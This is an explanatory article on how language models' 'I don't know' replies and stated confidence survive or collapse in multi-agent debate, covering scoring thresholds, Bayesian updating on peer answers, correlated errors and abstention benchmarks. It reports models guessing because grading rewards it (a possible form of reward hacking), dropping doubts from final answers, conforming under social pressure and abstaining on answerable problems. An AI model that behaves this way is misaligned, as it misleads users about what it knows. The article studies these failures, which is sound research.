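# How "I don't know" and expressed uncertainty spread or collapse among interacting language models

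## What does it mean for an "I don't know" to survive contact with other models?

Developers often have several language models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own before the group reports a result. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, and its purpose is to catch mistakes that a single model would miss. A model in the group may also reply that it does not know. Experiments have studied what happens to wrong answers in these debates far more closely than what happens to "I don't know" replies.

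Suppose three models are asked when a little-known computer scientist was born. Model A replies "I don't know". Models B and C both answer 3 July, each with 90% confidence. All three then see the full set of replies and answer again. B and C may have made the same mistake, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it looks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question of DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time. They asked for Kalai's birthday and told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

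If A now switches to 3 July, anyone who looks only at the last round sees three models in agreement and can't tell that one of them began without an answer.

### What counts as an abstention

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention, or declining to answer, as a spectrum. A model abstains fully if it says "I don't know" and stops, and partially if it says it cannot answer but then suggests what the answer might be. The survey formalizes this as a function that scores each response from 0 (a plain answer) to 1 (full abstention). A's first reply scores 1. "I can't confirm it, but perhaps 3 July" falls somewhere in between, so an experimenter has to decide whether to count it as an answer, and the same transcript can give different results under a strict rule and a lenient one.

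The survey gives three grounds for abstaining: the question has no determinable answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or a reply would conflict with human values. The third covers safety refusals, which don't express uncertainty. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may know the recipe, and a confident answer from another model gives it no reason to change its reply.

Researchers also need to separate blank output from an "I don't know". In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of several thousand debates and marked an agent as UNKNOWN whenever it gave no final answer. Some of those agents had reasoned about the question without reaching a conclusion, which is close to doubt. Others had returned nothing, perhaps because generation or formatting failed.

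Expressed uncertainty is any sign of doubt that a model gives with its output, including abstention. Other forms that Kalai and colleagues mention are hedging, leaving out details and asking questions. For example, "some time in autumn" expresses more uncertainty about a birthday than "30 September". Uncertainty can also be expressed numerically as stated confidence, which is the probability or score that a model reports for its own answer, such as B's 90%.

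Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain it through weather forecasts in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Likewise, a calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence. Calibration is a property of many answers, so one question cannot show whether B's 90% was calibrated. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing much, for example if it reports 10% confidence on every answer and is right a tenth of the time.

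### When abstaining is the better reply

Whether A should answer depends partly on what a mistake costs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost *L* points and an abstention earn 0. If *p* is the model's probability of being right, answering has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). That value is the answer threshold.

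With *L* = 1, the threshold is 50%, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With *L* = 3, the threshold is 75%. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points under the milder penalty, so it should answer. Under the harsher penalty, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain, even though its knowledge is the same.

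The idea is old. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should reject a case. It turns up in several equivalent forms. Kalai and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that penalising errors gives the same incentive as rewarding abstention: if abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, a guess pays only above 75%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) starts from a threshold τ and awards 1 − τ for a right answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which makes the expected score of answering simply *p* − τ. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer from a store of documents, sets the penalty at 4 and so the threshold at 80%. (Readers who consult the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues will find a penalty of 2 printed beside the 75% threshold. The paper's own formula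 gives 3.)

Most tests of language models set *L* to zero, so the threshold is also zero and any guess with some chance of being right beats an abstention. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for indicating uncertainty. They also cite results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. A debate scored this way can appear to improve just because the models have switched from abstaining to guessing.

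A scoring rule gives a model an incentive but no estimate of how likely it is to be right. According to Moon, a model can follow a stated threshold only if abstention is an available reply, it applies the threshold to a probability of being correct, and it has a usable estimate of that probability and acts on it. Discussion can interfere with each of these conditions. The second-round prompt may require an answer, the model may count how many peers agree instead of estimating a probability, or confident peers may raise its estimate more than their track record justifies.

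What peers say can change *p* but not the penalty for a mistake, so the threshold stays the same. If A gave its best guess a 30% chance of being right when alone, and 60% after reading B and C, it should now answer when *L* = 1 but still abstain when *L* = 3. Whether two agreeing peers justify a rise of that size depends on how accurate they are and how independently they reached their answers.

### How a debate runs

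Details vary, but a standard debate has four steps.

1. Each model answers alone, often with a stated confidence.
2. Each model receives the answers of its peers, usually with their confidence and explanations. A peer can be a real model or one that the experimenter has scripted.
3. Each model revises its answer or repeats it. The exchange and the revision may recur over several rounds.
4. A vote, an agreement or a moderator turns the separate answers into one result.

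In most of Pitre and colleagues' non-coding debates, three, five or seven agents talked for up to five rounds and stopped as soon as they agreed. If they never agreed, a moderator picked the final answer from their last answers and explanations. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of ending the discussion while holding everything else fixed. Under the voting rules, agents voted after the third turn and talked for another round if there was a tie. Under the consensus rules, the debate ended once more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents endorsed a single solution, depending on the rule.

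Their experiments also show that having each agent answer independently first is a design choice. In their default set-up, one agent drafted a solution and the others tended to polish it. Making every agent write its own draft first raised accuracy by 3.3% on average on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. Independent drafts matter even more for studying abstention, because only they show what a model would have said without its peers.

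The last step determines whether anyone outside the group sees A's doubt. Suppose A answers "I don't know" in every round. Under majority rule, B and C outvote A and the group reports 3 July, so a single model's abstention can survive every round and still not appear in the final result. Under unanimity, A's disagreement keeps the debate going until the rounds run out, and the result then depends on what the designers specified for that case. One option is group abstention, in which the group gives no answer or refers the question to a person.

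### What can happen to the abstention

Once the models have read one another's replies, A's "I don't know" has four possible fates:

- It persists, and A abstains again in the next round.
- It turns into a right answer.
- It turns into a wrong answer.
- It draws others into abstaining: B, say, reads A's reply and withdraws a date for which it has no support.

The last can happen alongside any of the others. It is a gain if B's date was wrong and a loss if the date was right.

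Commitment is a move from an abstention to a definite answer, whether right or wrong. Pitre and colleagues call this move "recovery", which suggests a repair, but they count any definite answer that follows an abstention. By that measure, 49.6% of UNKNOWN replies persisted into the next round. A change between definite answers is called a harmful revision if it goes from right to wrong and a beneficial revision if it goes from wrong to right.

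Conformity is a narrower term, for when a model moves towards its peers' answer because they gave it. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, because a model persuaded by a peer's argument would change its answer in the same way. Repeated copying can produce a cascade, in which later answers add no independent information, so three models that give the same date may all be relying on one guess.

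Three ratios summarise these movements. Persistence is the share of abstentions that are still abstentions in the next round. Coverage is the share of all questions that a model or group answers. Selective risk is the error rate among answered questions; Wen and colleagues call its complement, the accuracy on answered questions, "reliable accuracy". The invented counts below describe one model on 100 questions, before and after it reads its peers' answers.

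| Before reading peers | Right after | Wrong after | Abstains after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 43 | 3 | 2 | 48 |
| Wrong | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Abstains | 10 | 14 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 24 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 40 initial abstentions, 16 persist, or 40%. Dividing total abstentions after (20) by total abstentions before (40) would overstate persistence at 50%, because four of the later abstentions are new. Coverage rises from 60% to 80%, and selective risk rises from 20% (12 wrong out of 60 answered) to 30% (24 out of 80).

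The discussion raised the number of right answers from 48 to 56, so a study that reported only accuracy would record it as a success. But the total score fell from 36 to 32 with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, and from 12 to −16 with a penalty of 3. The scores fell because only 10 of the 24 commitments were right.

### Losing the words and losing the doubt

When A's answer changes from "I don't know" to "3 July", A may now assign the date a high enough probability to give it, or the probability may be no higher than before and only the answer has changed. Social psychologists call the first private acceptance and the second public compliance, and Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for this distinction inside language models.

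The researchers used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model first has to identify "Spain", which nobody in the conversation mentions. The model first answered alone. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. As it began its second answer, the researchers decoded its internal state with the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading which words a model is poised to produce. They measured how often the original middle step ranked among the top 100 entries of the vocabulary, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity.

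Among agents that had given in to their peers, the difference was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.24 for Gemma-4-E4B-it. It was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but rose to 0.25 when the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer. So some models still computed the premise of an answer they had stopped giving. Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. A low reading also proves little, since a model told what to say may never compute its own answer.

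The experiment also concerned facts that the models knew. It shows that a model can retain some trace of an answer it has given up, but not whether it can retain doubt in the same way. A test of this could keep the peers' answers in view, tell A that no peer will see its reply, and ask how probable it is that 3 July is right. Asking in a fresh conversation would not work, because without the discussion in view A would be back where it was in the first round. If A gave a probability below the threshold for answering, it would still be in doubt and would only have stopped saying so. Its figures would first need checking against questions with known answers, because a model's raw self-assessment cannot be read directly as a probability of being right.

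The distinction makes no difference to the other models in the group, because they read only what A writes, but it matters to whoever designs the procedure. A private ballot at the end could recover doubt that A still has but no longer states. But if A now rates the date as probable, the only remaining evidence of its earlier doubt is the record of the first round.

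## When should a model give up "I don't know" after seeing a peer's answer?

A peer's answer is evidence about the question, so a model that abstained can be right to answer after reading it if the evidence raises the probability of the model's best option above the answer threshold. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much that probability should change.

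### One peer

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives option A a 40% chance of being right and B, C and D 20% each. Since 40% is below the 50% threshold that applies when *L* = 1, the model abstains. It then sees that a peer chose B. On questions like this one, the peer picks the right option 70% of the time and each of the three wrong options 10% of the time.

Bayes' rule multiplies each option's starting probability by the chance that the peer would answer B if that option were right. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.22, makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

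| Option | Before | Chance that the peer answers B if this option is right | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 18% |
| B | 20% | 70% | 0.14 | 64% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 9% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 9% |

With *L* = 1, the model should now answer B, for an expected score of about 0.27. With *L* = 3, the threshold is 75% and the model should keep abstaining, because answering would have an expected score of about −0.45.

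The calculation is quicker in odds. B starts at 1 to 4 against the other options together. The peer is seven times as likely to answer B when B is right as when it is wrong, so the odds become 7 to 4, which is 64%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general rule in logarithms. In plain odds, a source that is right with probability *r* on a question with *k* options, and whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, multiplies the odds of its answer by (*k* − 1) × *r*/(1 − *r*). By this rule, the peer must be right more than 57% of the time to justify answering B when *L* = 1, and more than 80% when *L* = 3. A peer that is right 25% of the time does no better than a random pick, so its multiplier is 1 and its answer should not change the odds.

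The model's own leaning matters too. If the peer had chosen A, the probability of A would have risen to 82%, enough to answer even when *L* = 3. If the model had started with no leaning, at 25% for each option, the probability of B would have ended at 70%, which is the peer's accuracy.

The 70% must be the peer's accuracy on questions like this one, which may be far lower than its average over all questions. If the peer is right only 40% of the time on such questions, the multiplier falls to 2. B's probability then reaches 33%, the same as A's, and the model should abstain under both penalties.

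A peer's errors may also cluster on one option. Suppose B is a tempting wrong answer, and the peer chooses it in 80% of its mistakes when B is wrong. The peer is still right 70% of the time, but it answers B in 24% of the cases where another option is right, so seeing it answer B raises the probability of B to only 42%. An answer deserves less weight if the peer often gives it by mistake.

### A second peer that copies the first

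A second peer, also right 70% of the time, answers B as well. If the two worked independently, each answer multiplies the odds on B by seven, which brings them to 49 to 4, or a 92% probability. But if the second peer copied the first, it would have answered B whether or not B was right, so its answer adds no evidence and the probability is still 64%. Treating the copy as independent does no harm when *L* = 1, since 64% already justifies answering. When *L* = 3, it leads the model to answer at an expected score of about −0.45 instead of abstaining for 0.

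Copying others can be rational. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which a cascade starts when earlier choices point strongly enough one way that each rational agent ignores its own information.

Language models can make the same mistakes even when they answer separately. They learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so an error that is common in the text, or a wrong option that looks right, can mislead several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. When both models were more accurate, their mistakes coincided more often, even if different companies had built them. In *Do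 Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Models also tend to fail on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means identical errors. The paper converts a correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). By this formula, the three models count as about 1.4 independent judges, and a group of ten smaller open-weight judges, with a correlation of 0.21, counts as about 3.5. This number measures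 lost information and does not predict how accurate a vote will be.

The next table applies these figures to the worked example, in which each peer is right 70% of the time and both answer B. The correlation and the rates of shared mistakes come from different tasks, so the table only illustrates how much they can matter.

| How the two peers' errors are related | Probability of B | Expected score of answering when *L* = 3 |
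|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 92% | 0.70 |
| Errors coincide only by chance, but 60% of joint errors are the same wrong answer | 87% | 0.49 |
| Error correlation 0.56, and 60% of joint errors are the same | 79% | 0.14 |
| Error correlation 0.56, and 87% of joint errors are the same | 72% | −0.14 |
| The second peer copies the first | 64% | −0.45 |

The same correlation can hold between the abstaining model and its peer. If each is right 70% of the time overall and their errors correlate at 0.56, the peer is right on only about 31% of the questions the model would get wrong. If the model abstains on those questions, the 40% case above may therefore be more realistic than the 70% one.

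Choosing different kinds of model helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. But the open-weight judges were much less accurate. A mixed group of eleven voted correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

Agreement between models is much better evidence when wrong answers tend to differ. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of references written by language models, found that 28.6% of the citations a model produced in only one of three attempts matched a real publication, compared with 88.9% of those that recurred. Citations that several models produced independently were also more likely to be real. There are countless ways to invent a reference, so two invented ones rarely match. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement across models also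 picked out correct solutions to reasoning problems better than a single model's verdict did, and attributes this to errors that differ between models.

Dates of birth have the same property. Two models that guess separately will hardly ever both choose 3 July. When they do, probably either the date is right or something has led both to the same mistake, such as an error on a widely copied web page, and their agreement alone doesn't show which.

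A model that knows about the copying can in principle correct for it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models by showing them news reports about invented people and asking whether the claims were true. Two locally run models accepted far more false claims when shown three reports instead of one, and ignored a note that all the reports were reprints of a single story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. Because the note disclosed the copying, the experiment doesn't show that any model can detect it unaided.

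### Questions that no peer can answer

The multiplier is above 1 only if the peer is more likely to answer B when B is right than when B is wrong. If the peer has learned nothing relevant to the question, it is equally likely to answer B in both cases, so the multiplier is exactly 1 and twenty such peers provide no more evidence than one. The same holds when the question has no right answer, even if the peers agree.

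Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, wrote 10,000 prompts of 32 random characters each and told models to choose A, B, C or D. The prompts had no correct answer, but several pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations as high as 0.35. Because the models were not allowed to answer "I don't know", their shared habits of picking letters looked like shared opinions.

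*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, used questions that look answerable but are about made-up concepts. One model wrote a multiple-choice question about such a concept and marked one option as correct. Another model, which saw only the question and the shuffled options, chose an answer. Across 13 models, the answers given matched the marked option 54% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the first model wrote a textbook-style paragraph about the concept before writing the question, the match rose to 86%, even though the second model never saw the paragraph.

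Some models often refused the simpler questions, saying the concept seemed fictional, but refusals almost disappeared on the questions built from a paragraph. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which still refused some of these but answered 87%, up from 44% of the simpler questions. So the invented questions that produced the most agreement also produced the fewest abstentions. A model that takes agreement as a sign that a question has an answer would be wrong about these questions.

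### What if the peer's reliability is unknown?

An obvious objection to the worked example is that it treats the 70% figure as known. In practice, a model receives only a peer's answer and perhaps a stated confidence, and the peer's accuracy on this kind of question is unknown.

Ignoring the peer does not avoid the problem, because it amounts to treating the peer as a random picker. The model can instead average over the accuracies it thinks the peer might have. If the peer is equally likely to be right 70% or 40% of the time, its average accuracy is 55% and B rises to 48%, just short of the threshold when *L* = 1. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) analyses such an agent, which follows Bayes' rule but is unsure what kind of source its information comes from. The agent can look stubborn to an observer who knows that the source is good.

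A record of a peer's past answers helps estimate its accuracy, but a short record leaves a wide range. If the peer got 14 of 20 comparable questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 48% to 85%, which includes both the 57% needed when *L* = 1 and the 80% needed when *L* = 3. A few hundred questions would be enough to estimate its accuracy to within about five points. They could also show which peers make the same mistakes, which is partly why Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a set of trusted examples. The peer's stated confidence is a poor substitute for this record, because in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' tests of five open-weight models, it tracked agreement with other models about as well as it tracked accuracy.

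Models differ in how well they use information about a peer's reliability. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 simulated tasks with an imperfect partner. The instructions stated how likely the partner was to perform well, and at each of three stages the model made a decision, such as whether to rely on the partner, check its work or take over. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 314 tasks. The other six models did so in 56% to 82% of tasks, and often checked the partner's work when checking was not worthwhile. Giving the models the exact probabilities had mixed results. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but got three decisions wrong that it had previously got right. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemma 3 12B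 changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants when a peer of stated accuracy disagreed with it.

If the peer's record is too thin, the model can ask for the peer's reasons, but should do so only when some possible reply would change its decision. If there is no record and the reasons can't be checked, the model should keep abstaining unless its honest estimate of the peer's average accuracy is high enough.

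### The answer, the argument and the pressure to agree

The discussion so far covers bare answers, whose value depends entirely on who gave them. An argument can carry information of its own. If a peer supplies a derivation and the model verifies every step, the conclusion holds even if the peer has a poor record or copied the derivation.

Abstaining can still be the right choice after a peer gives a sound argument. Suppose the peer shows only that option A is impossible. Removing A raises B, C and D to 33% each, which is too low to answer under either penalty. If the model can't check an argument, the weight it deserves depends on how often the peer would argue as persuasively for a wrong option. If the peer argues equally well for whatever it chooses, its argument adds no evidence beyond its answer. Checking helps only if the model acts on the result. Kawada and Kellis found that on some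 logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the candidate answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

A model may also give up "I don't know" because agreement seems to be wanted. This is normative influence, which Deutsch and Gerard (1955) defined in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* as conforming to what others expect. They distinguished it from informational influence, which is accepting what another person says "as evidence about reality". A peer's bare answer and its argument both work through informational influence.

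They tried to separate the two in an experiment. Students at New York University did an easy task, matching the length of a line to one of three others, after learning the judgements of three supposed fellow participants. On 24 of the 36 trials, the others were unanimously and plainly wrong. Students who sat with them and answered aloud gave the same wrong answer 7.1 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions and pressed buttons did so 5.9 times, although they received the same information. In another version with partitions, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, and the average rose to 12.5. The prize rewarded accuracy, but it also gave the students a group to belong to, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. It may also have made the others' judgements seem more careful, so the increase may not be entirely normative.

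Deutsch and Gerard also predicted that people who are unsure of their own judgement are more open to both informational and normative influence. They added, without data, that someone who thinks the others find the question just as hard has no reason to trust any one of them more than himself, though agreement among several unsure judges may still be some evidence. This limit doesn't apply to normative influence, which grows as a person becomes less committed to his own view. If the same holds for language models, a question that they all find hard would give a model less reason to treat a peer's answer as evidence, but would make it more likely to give up "I don't know" just to conform.

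The distinction applies to models even if we don't assume that they want to be liked, because an experimenter can hold the peers' answers fixed and change only who will see the reply. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) did this with a vote on whether to display an apple or a banana, where no answer is correct. Four of six models sided with their peers more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. A public ballot doesn't change the probability that an answer is right or the penalty for a mistake. In the worked example, B stays at 64% however many peers are watching, so when *L* = 3 the model should still reply "I don't know".

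## Are models' "I don't know" answers well founded before any peer speaks?

Models' "I don't know" answers are often poorly founded even when the models are tested alone. They answer many questions that have no answer and decline questions they could have got right. An abstention is worth preserving in a debate only if the model really does not know the answer, so anyone studying how debate affects abstentions needs to know how common both errors are.

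### Answering questions that have no answer

"My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, use this example to introduce a test built from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds:

- Answer unknown: nobody has an agreed answer, and further details would not help.
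- False premise: the question assumes something untrue.
- Stale: the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- Subjective: the answer depends on personal views or experience.
- Underspecified context: the background lacks a detail that the answer needs, as with the dog.
- Underspecified intent: the wording leaves unclear what the user wants.

For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers took ordinary exam problems and deleted everything before the final question.

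A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Abstentions included "I don't know", caveats, and partial answers. The classifier was correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, which is good enough for comparing models but risky for following one abstention through a debate. If it misclassified 12% of abstentions at random, about 12% of those that never changed would seem to turn into answers in the next round.

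The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Average recall barely improved with size across Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, did worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is meant to help. When the researchers let one model reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall stayed flat or dropped. The models often expressed doubts in their working that they left out of the final answer, and sometimes they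 invented the missing details. In a debate where peers see only final answers, they would not see those doubts.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones can do well when the prompt lists abstention as an option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three small commercial models from 2026 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). On logic problems whose premises did not settle the conclusion, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. This task is easier than AbstentionBench, where most questions offer no such option and the model has to point out the problem unprompted.

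### Declining questions that have one

The same three models also chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of problems that had an answer. Ling and colleagues gave them 1,000 logic problems, half with the answer "true" and half "false", first with only those two options and then with "Unknown" added. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, compared with only 1.2 points on ordinary four-option questions.

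The word itself mattered little. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed how often models chose the extra option by at most 6.2 points. One model generated an explanation that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

The researchers then removed the extra option and asked each model again about the problems it had abstained on. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If a model can either answer a problem correctly or only guess at random, the models could have answered about 32% of the problems they abstained on, since 32% plus half of the remaining 68% is 66%. Accuracy varied widely, and GPT-5.4-nano scored 52.5% on the harder of the two problem sets, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

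In a separate test, the models had to choose between two reasons for abstaining, that they were unable to answer or that the problem was objectively unanswerable. They chose the second in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and problem set. This was always wrong, because all of the problems had answers. In a debate, calling a problem unanswerable could also mislead peers more than a plain "I don't know" would, because it gives them a reason to withdraw their own answers.

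These replies may not all be abstentions in the usual sense. In this kind of logic problem, "Unknown" is a valid third answer, meaning the premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may wrongly conclude that none exists. That would explain why it attributes its "Unknown" to the problem, why longer proofs produced more "Unknown" replies, and why the effect almost disappeared on four-option questions. On this reading, many of the replies are mistakes in logic rather than cases of a model understating what it knows, but they would still enter a debate as "I don't know".

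The models were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered, so they had mostly abstained on harder ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on *L*, the penalty for a mistake. The scores below are calculated from the average results per 100 problems.

| Options offered | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" | Score when *L* = 1 | Score when *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0 | 58.8 | 17.6 |
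| True, false, "Unknown" | 59.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 53.5 | 41.5 |

The extra option lowers the models' score by about five points when the penalty is 1 and more than doubles it when the penalty is 3. The experiment stated no penalty, so the models had no information about how cautious to be.

Abstentions on open-ended factual questions can be much better founded. Kalai and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice. With no scoring instructions, it left 63.2% of the questions unanswered and answered 16.0% correctly. When told that mistakes carried no penalty and that it should guess, it left only 1.5% unanswered, but its correct answers rose to just 21.8%. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so most of the original abstentions reflected real ignorance. Forced guesses succeed much less often on SimpleQA than on true-or-false problems, partly because a question about someone's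 birthday, for example, has hundreds of possible answers instead of two.

### The case that grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) gave an influential explanation of why models guess when they have no basis for an answer. It starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is true, minus some correction terms. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

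Later training could teach the model to abstain instead. The paper argues that grading discourages this, because most benchmarks score an abstention no better than a mistake. Even for a model that can search the web, guessing raises the expected score when the search doesn't settle the question.

The mathematics shows what a model that maximised its score would do. It explains real models only if this kind of grading dominates and developers train and select models to do well under it. The review of ten benchmarks supports the first condition. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence for the second. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers published each stage of its training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example responses and human preferences, then declined after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. They suspect the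 reward caused the decline but did not isolate its effect. Training can also make models more likely to abstain. Ling and colleagues traced models' tendency to choose the "Unknown" option mainly to instruction tuning, the stage in which models learn from example responses, although the effect largely disappeared in the bigger versions of the one model family where they varied size.

A model may invent an answer because it cannot retrieve the fact, because training rewarded it for not abstaining, or both. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper names both causes but has no experiment to tell them apart. The 2026 paper compares obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but what counts as an honest reply differs. The paper presents this comparison as a complement to the 2025 theory, not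 a correction.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations alongside the incentive account. One is that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their judgements can reward agreement over accuracy. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues, in OpenAI's summary of their work, reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the truth as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues count only plausible falsehoods, which excludes "I don't know".

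Kalai and colleagues want each benchmark question's instructions to include the scoring for mistakes and abstentions, which they call an open rubric. They would apply it to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence by comparison. A model could then guess when the instructions set no penalty for mistakes and abstain when they set a large one.

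Their 2026 paper tests whether stating a rubric changes which methods look worth adopting. The method it tests makes a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. On SimpleQA with no stated rubric, the method lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. According to the paper, people rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, so a model that follows stated rubrics well may still misjudge how cautious to be in ordinary use.

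### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

An open rubric can measure caution only if models adjust to it, and there is conflicting evidence on whether they do. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them small or mid-sized. They told the models that a right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a fixed number of points, which varied between runs from 0.1 to 100. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). For GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, each penalty setting used 128 questions. The models also stated their confidence.

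A model should answer only when its confidence exceeds about 9% if the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1, and 99% if the penalty is 100. The models should therefore have abstained far more often under heavier penalties, but they still answered almost everything. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51% under penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 91%. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. An instruction to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

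Kalai and colleagues queried Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 and found that these models responded more to the stated threshold. As it rose from 0 to 50%, 75% and 90%, the models abstained more at each step, with one exception. But they still answered too often at 75% and 90%, where all four had negative average scores and would have scored higher by never answering.

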